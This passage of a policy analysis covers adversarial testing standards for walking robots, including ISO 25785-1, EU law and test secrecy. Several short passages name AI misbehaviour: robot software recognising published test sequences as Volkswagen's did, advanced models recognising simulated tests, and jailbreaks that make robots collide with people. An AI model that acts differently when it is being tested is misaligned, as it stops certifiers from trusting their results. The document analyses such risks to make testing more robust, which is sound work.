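If QDFuzz were the official test, the first policy would look much safer than before, although other methods found more ways to make it crash. Its failure rate in 1,000 random set-ups rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, but that is only three more crashes and could be chance. By contrast, the policy retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes improved against all six methods, even though SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes beforehand. Training for a test is therefore not always harmful, but the certifier cannot tell a general improvement from a narrow one by repeating the same test, as the re-attack at ETH Zurich also showed.

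Evaluators have traditionally kept test scenarios secret so that systems can't recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows the risk of publishing them, since the cars' software recognised the published laboratory cycle and cut emissions properly only during the test. A walking robot's software could recognise a standard sequence of pushes just as easily, whether or not anyone intended it to.

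Keeping test scenarios secret also creates problems. A maker that fails a hidden test cannot check whether the scenario was possible or within the limits, and may suspect that the laboratory favoured a competitor. The collection becomes less secret with use. If a laboratory draws 20 of its 200 scenarios at random for each test and then shows them to the maker, a maker will have seen about half of them after seven tests. Large companies that submit many products would see more scenarios than small ones, which would give them an advantage.

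A standard can avoid much of this by publishing the method and keeping secret only the random numbers that generate the scenarios. The laboratory would draw them after the maker has submitted the final policy, perhaps from a public lottery so that nobody can choose them. Everyone would know how the test works and what limits apply, but makers couldn't train for the particular scenarios. Secrecy matters even less if the test uses an adversary trained against the submitted policy, because its attacks don't exist before the policy is submitted.

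The maker could still train the robot against the published method and make it robust to that method alone, so the laboratory should add at least one unannounced search method. After a failure, the laboratory would give the maker the complete sequence, the simulator version and the measurements used to set the limits. The maker could replay the failure and appeal if the laboratory exceeded the limits or the simulator was wrong. The laboratory would then stop using that scenario as a secret test. The evaluation methodology of Common Criteria (2022) requires developers' test plans to be detailed enough for others to reproduce, and a robot laboratory should meet the same standard when it reports a failure.

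### How much access a tester needs

A *black-box* test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A *white-box* test also uses its internals, such as the network's weights. Makers prefer black-box tests because the weights may be their most valuable secret, and regulators like being able to apply them to any product. But attacks on machine-learning systems often depend on access to the internals. A table of attacks on robots' vision in the survey by Li and colleagues lists 20 white-box methods and 9 black-box ones.

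The weights matter most when the policy has many inputs. With them, a tester can calculate in one pass how a small change in each input would alter the output. Without them, the simplest method is to change one input at a time and query the policy after each change. This takes only 48 extra queries for a controller with 48 inputs, which is trivial. But a colour camera image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so a single image would take almost a million queries. Other black-box methods can use fewer queries, but a tester without the weights is still at a large disadvantage.

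For balance, the weights help less than these figures suggest. They reveal which sensor error would change the next joint target most, but a fall depends on many decisions and on the robot's mechanics. The adversary that toppled the controller from the DARPA challenge did not need the weights. It needed the robot's observations and a very large number of simulated runs. A standard therefore has several levels of access to choose from:

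| Access | What the tester can do | What the maker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | Push it, change the floor, send commands | Almost nothing |
| A sealed copy of the policy that runs in the tester's simulator | Train adversaries over millions of runs | A copy that someone might try to imitate |
| The sealed copy and the robot's internal sensor readings | Time attacks to the robot's state and inject sensor errors | Details of its sensors and estimator |
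| The weights as well | Calculate sensitive inputs directly and attempt mathematical proofs | The policy itself |

An adversarial search can't rely on tests of the physical robot alone, because no laboratory can make a real robot fall thousands of times. For walking robots, the sealed copy with sensor readings seems to be the best minimum level of access. The case for access to the weights is stronger for robots that rely heavily on cameras.

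Supervised access could protect the maker's secrets. The tester would work on a computer at the maker's site or a neutral site, and take away only the results and the sequences that caused failures. The maker's engineers could watch but not change anything. This works only if the tested copy is the same policy that runs in the product. To verify this, the tester can check the software's digital fingerprint on a robot bought from stock, then feed the same 1,000 recorded observations to that robot and the test copy and confirm that the joint targets match.

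Supervised testing on the maker's computer also lets the maker control how much searching the tester can do. An overloaded machine or slow approval of each new program could waste most of the test budget. The standard would have to guarantee a number of simulated runs rather than days on site, and let the tester bring its own search software without showing it to the maker first.

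## Who has to agree on a standard, and what delays them?

Many robot makers sit on the committees that would write the rules they would have to follow, such as one guaranteeing an independent tester a certain number of simulated runs. At ISO, national standards bodies such as BSI send experts to write a draft, then vote on it.

### One draft's route through ISO

ISO 25785-1, the draft safety standard for balancing robots in industry, is about halfway through this process. The dates in the table come from ISO, ZDNet Korea's report of a talk by Carole Franklin of the automation association A3, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's catalogue entry *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025).

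| Stage | What happens | ISO 25785-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies on the committee vote on whether to start, and several must promise experts | Approved in May 2025 |
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | At this stage by June 2025; meetings in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul |
| Committee draft | National bodies on the committee comment, and the working group revises | Consultation open in June 2026 |
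| Enquiry | All ISO members can vote and comment for 12 weeks | To come |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text for eight weeks | To come |
| Publication | ISO sells the standard | Planned for about May 2028 |

To pass the enquiry vote, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. A minority of countries can therefore block a clause that most others want, so working groups try to settle disputes before the vote.

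Franklin calls the 36-month schedule fast for a standard, and the history of the main standard for industrial robots supports her view. According to Genorma's *ISO/FDIS 10218-1.2* (2024), the final draft of the current ISO 10218-1 went to an eight-week vote in October 2024, and ISO published it the following February, about fourteen years after the edition it replaced.

A maker can retrain a walking policy in twenty minutes. If it releases a new policy every month, it will release 36 while the committee writes ISO 25785-1. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the maker could release another 60 before the first review. A good test applies to any version, so the standard can still be useful, but its search methods could become outdated because researchers publish better ones every year.

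### Who can afford to take part

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an account by a participating supplier, describes multi-day meetings, with smaller groups drafting text in between. Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, put attendance in Barcelona at 40 to 50, so many of the experts probably do not travel to every meeting.

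If each trip costs €2,500 and takes a week, a researcher who attends three meetings a year for three years would spend €22,500 and nine weeks, not counting drafting. A company can justify this expense because, as Novanta points out, its staff learn early what the market expects and where regulation is heading. A university researcher usually gets more credit for publishing a paper than for working on a standard.

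Novanta describes the participants as manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts. Neither its account nor Franklin's mentions anyone who specialises in making learned policies fail, though some of the 120 participants may well do so. Such people do take part in standards work; the robot-testing researcher Bowen Weng, for example, is the contact for ASTM's proposed push test. But there are few such specialists, and Sárosi found that current humanoid research lags in adopting the key safety standards.

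A committee without a specialist in adversarial testing could easily adopt a search for failures that looks rigorous but finds few, such as one that uses an adversary trained to minimise the robot's own reward. Paying for a few specialists to attend would be a cheap remedy. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in European standardisation.

### Failures that makers keep to themselves

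A committee needs records of real falls to set sensible disturbance limits, and robot makers have most of those records. But a maker that describes its robots' falls to a working group reveals their weaknesses to competitors in the group, and perhaps to lawyers for people who later sue it.

The law protects trade secrets better during certification than in a standards committee. Article 49 of the Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires everyone who carries out tasks under it to keep trade secrets confidential, unless disclosure is in the public interest. It still lets authorities and notified bodies exchange information and issue warnings. A maker therefore has some legal protection when it gives a notified body a sealed copy of its trained policy, but a working group would need its own confidentiality agreement.

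Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation incidents from American pilots and others, and removed the names before sharing them. A neutral body could collect reports of robot falls in the same way and give the committee only combined figures, such as falls per 1,000 hours by type of floor. If only three companies make a certain kind of robot, though, competitors could probably guess whose robots had fallen.

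### Overlapping committees and texts for sale

Franklin says the working group is defining the scope of ISO 25785-1 precisely to avoid duplicating ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, and ISO 13482, for service robots. This prevents contradictory rules but splits some jobs between standards. For example, ISO 25785-1 would cover a four-legged robot while it inspects a hospital's plant room, but not when it then walks through the public lobby.

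Work on learned controllers is also divided among several groups. The same ISO robotics committee has also recently set up a group on datasets for humanoids, which Franklin expects to discuss what data AI-based humanoids need to be safe and reliable. A separate ISO and IEC committee handles AI testing, and ASTM and IEEE have their own projects. Each group could reasonably assume that another will write the adversarial balance test.

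Proposals for dividing the work also differ. Prather and Keller propose giving test methods to ASTM, metrics to IEEE and safety thresholds to ISO. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather instead proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST lead on measuring stability, while ISO and ANSI write rules for how a humanoid should behave when it loses its balance. Either division could work, but only if the organisations agree on one. The second does not assign any organisation to decide how hard a tester may push the robot.

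Outsiders find it hard to spot such gaps because ISO sells its standards, usually with only a summary available for free, and working drafts circulate among the experts. A researcher with a better attack may not know that the committee is about to adopt a worse one. National bodies such as BSI invite public comments at the enquiry stage, but by then the main choices are hard to change. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in access to harmonised standards can override the standards bodies' copyright because these texts have legal effects, but the ruling does not give the public access to working drafts.

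### Laboratories, and the cost to small firms

Accreditors normally approve a laboratory for particular tests. No standards body has published an adversarial test for walking robots, so a laboratory that wants accreditation for one would have to develop and validate its own. Few laboratories will invest in this without customers, and robot makers have little reason to pay for a test that no standard requires. Meanwhile, the committee needs at least six laboratories to take part in an interlaboratory study before it can rely on the test.

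Convergent Robotics, a new independent laboratory announced by Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, may help. It will look for dangerous failures in AI-controlled machines. The founders plan to use real robots from the start because they expect advanced models to recognise simulated tests. They say realistic physical tests are expensive and need substantial new methods and infrastructure. As founders they have an interest in saying so, but the impactor study gives their claim some support, since its 36 hits covered only three controllers.

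The simulated search is cheap, at least for a walking policy with few inputs. Most of the money goes to measuring the disturbance limits, running hardware trials and paying the independent tester. These costs are largely fixed, so small firms pay more per robot. If they come to €100,000, a firm that sells 2,000 robots pays €50 per robot, and one that sells 20 pays €5,000. A shared simulator and public measurements of common floor types would narrow the gap. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because their robots can injure people just as badly by falling on them.

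### Does publishing an attack help attackers?

A standard would publish working methods for making robots fall, and makers may object that criminals could use them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that instructions written to bypass a robot's safety rules could make commercially available robots deliberately collide with people. Researchers have published such attacks.

The recipe for toppling a robot adds little to what an attacker can already do. The search needs the robot's sensor readings and a way to change its orientation estimate or push it at the right moment. Someone with that much access to the software could switch off the motors instead. An attack that uses only walking commands would be more worrying, because a stolen remote control might be enough to carry it out. Commands alone did not topple the controller from the DARPA challenge, but they might topple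 a weaker one.

A sequence that topples a particular product is more sensitive than the general method. The tester should give it to the maker and the authorities first, and publish it only after the maker has had time to repair the robots. Repairs could take longer than for ordinary software because, as Alt and colleagues note, reconfiguring a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They also favour selective publication, but their reason is that methods for evaluating robots can speed up the development of more capable ones.

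If only the maker knows the sequence, buyers cannot check whether the repair worked. A fixed deadline for publishing it, as is common in software security, would limit how long buyers have to rely on the maker's claim.

### What European law will require

Buyers can ignore a standard, so committees work faster when a law depends on the result. In Europe, several dates fall close together:

| Date | What changes |
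|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| About May 2028 | ISO plans to publish ISO 25785-1 |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products; equivalent requirements for machinery must apply under the Machinery Regulation |

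The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) shows a project to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard and links it to the Machinery Regulation. The finished standard could therefore give makers a presumption of conformity, but it will arrive about sixteen months after they have to comply. Other machinery standards were also late. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), the Commission had not yet published its first decision listing harmonised standards under the regulation in April 2026.

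#### "Self-evolving behaviour"

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that an outside body must always help assess. The list includes machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. If such a system is built into a machine, the outside body checks only that system. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and makers could read the term in two ways.

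Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term covers any system whose behaviour came from machine learning, including a reinforcement-learning policy that stopped learning before delivery. Intertek sells this kind of assessment, so it gains from a broad reading. But the law firm Gowling WLG also says in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that a notified body will need to certify any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

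The narrow reading covers only systems that keep changing in use. Annex III gives it some support by requiring makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, since a policy with fixed weights has no intended evolution. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one is better suited to the danger, because fixing the weights does not make a policy's failures any easier to foresee. The Commission's guide to the regulation could settle which reading applies, but the chapters available so far are drafts that may still change, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy.

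Part A also applies only if the policy ensures a safety function. The maker of the inspection robot could argue that balance is ordinary performance and that a separate scanner protects people. The maker could use either this argument or the narrow reading to avoid the outside check that Part A requires, even though a fall might injure someone.

#### Corruption of control systems

According to Gowling WLG, the regulation requires makers to protect hardware that transmits signals or data against accidental or intentional corruption. They must also identify and protect the software and data that compliance depends on, and design the machine so that unauthorised interference does not create a hazard.

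These rules would help a certifier confirm that the delivered policy is the one that was tested. They would help less when a foot slips and the tilt estimate drifts by 3°, because the estimator is wrong but nobody has altered the data. A maker could therefore meet the rules on corruption with encryption and access controls, without ever testing the policy against sensor errors.

Gowling WLG says that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" will explicitly include malicious acts by third parties, but the definition in Annex III does not mention them. It covers unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", which is closer to overloading the robot than to a cyberattack.

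#### The AI Act and the gap until 2028

The EU's AI Act originally applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues described as confusing and tangled. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. It also instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (EUR-Lex).

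Lawmakers delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties and gave late standards as one reason. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the standards. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The published standard covers how a provider manages quality, so a maker could comply with it without testing how its robot responds to a push.

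In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the gap before the new machinery rules arrive. It describes a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Makers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the confederation argues that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

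EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, expresses less alarm. It notes that lawmakers moved the requirements instead of dropping them, and that the general health and safety requirements still apply to every machine. Article 45 of the Machinery Regulation also requires a member state to order corrections, a withdrawal or a recall if a compliant product, such as a robot, still presents a risk. But an authority would normally find that risk after an accident, whereas the confederation wants the system tested before it reaches the warehouse.

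The new requirements may also miss many walking robots. The confederation explains that the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity check. A frozen policy that does not count as "self-evolving" could therefore be exempt from both the outside check in 2027 and the AI requirements in 2028. The Commission would do more for safety by defining "self-evolving" than by finishing the new requirements a few months early.

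### China and the United States

China's government has more direct influence over how quickly standards are developed. In early 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry released a framework for humanoid robot standards that more than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. The framework has six parts, from components to safety and ethics.

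A draft guideline followed in August. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that it aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. The ministry took comments until 23 September. If the count started then, committees would have to finish between three and four standards a month to reach 100 by the end of 2028. China approved six humanoid standards in October, which suggests that the target is plausible.

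The draft also proposes standard ways to grade capabilities and a unique identifier for each humanoid. The identifier would be useful for safety if operators included it in reports of falls, because investigators could then trace a fall to a machine and its software version.

One ministry can prevent the gaps and duplication that trouble international committees, but it also promotes the industry. In June, it helped launch an initiative to put humanoids into regular use by the end of 2026 and build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. A demanding adversarial test would slow that down. Drafters producing three or four standards a month would also have little time for interlaboratory studies, though the draft guideline allows for later updates.

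The United States relies on voluntary standards from private organisations, and federal law directs agencies to use them where practical. The workplace-safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Employers still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and an injured worker's lawyer can ask why a company ignored a published standard. Franklin says companies also have to comply once customers or regulators ask for a certificate.

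NIST supplies much of the measurement science, including the tests for response robots. In 2025 it began a pilot in which it drafts preliminary AI standards from public comments and passes them to private bodies to finish. These "zero drafts" address AI in general, and one of the topics is testing and evaluation. The approach would suit an adversarial test for robots, because outside researchers can comment without joining a committee or paying for a text. However, using the resulting standard would be voluntary, so a maker whose robot did badly could omit the test from its marketing.

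### Publish early or wait?

People who want to delay standards fear that a committee will make a poor method official. Novanta says that one of the working group's main challenges is to avoid overly prescriptive requirements, so that makers can choose how to achieve a safe outcome as AI-driven control advances. Those who favor waiting can also point to MDPFuzz, a fuzz-testing method that simplified versions of it often beat. Early standards may also favor the companies that wrote them. If the drafters all make four-legged robots of about 50 kg, they may choose a test that a newcomer's lighter or wheeled robot fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

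Delay also causes problems, and the AI Act is the clearest example. Lawmakers set the duties first, most of the standards did not arrive, and the duties were postponed by sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for AI in regulated products. In the meantime, each buyer has to invent its own test or trust the maker's. Franklin adds that agreed international standards spare companies from redesigning a robot for each country, which matters most to small firms. Perlo and colleagues want both mandatory testing and industry-led standards. The standards would provide some clarity until slower legislation arrives.

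When a subject is still developing, ISO can publish a *technical specification* instead of a full standard. A specification needs less agreement, and the committee reviews it after three years instead of five. ISO/TS 15066, on robots that work beside people, is an encouraging precedent because it gave makers force limits in 2016, nine years before ISO moved most of the specification's rules into ISO 10218. It also illustrates a risk, since an interim document can remain the main reference for a long time, along with any mistakes in it.

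The adversarial search would suit a technical specification. The committee could keep the definition of failure, the reporting rules and the method for measuring disturbance limits in the main text, because these should change slowly. It could put the search methods, reference policies and test budgets in an annex that it updates more often. Laboratories could then practise on the same procedure and produce the data for a later standard.

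In Europe, following a technical specification does not give a robot maker a presumption of conformity, although the Commission's October proposal on interim outputs might change that. A specification therefore has less legal value, but a weak method would also do less damage, because no maker could use it to claim compliance automatically.

A standards body can also start with a test method that has no pass mark, as ISO did in July 2026 with its walking tests for legged robots. A maker may then advertise the result as proof of safety, even though ISO says the tests are not meant for that. A test method for adversarial search should therefore require the maker to publish the search budget, the limits and any failures along with the result.

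Publishing a technical specification early seems the better choice, because a committee learns little about a method until laboratories use it, and can correct a weak one afterwards. Even then, if a working group started in January 2027 and finished in 18 months, the specification would appear in July 2028, two months after the planned date for ISO 25785-1. A warehouse that wants to buy a walking robot in 2027 will have to write the adversarial search into its purchase contract.
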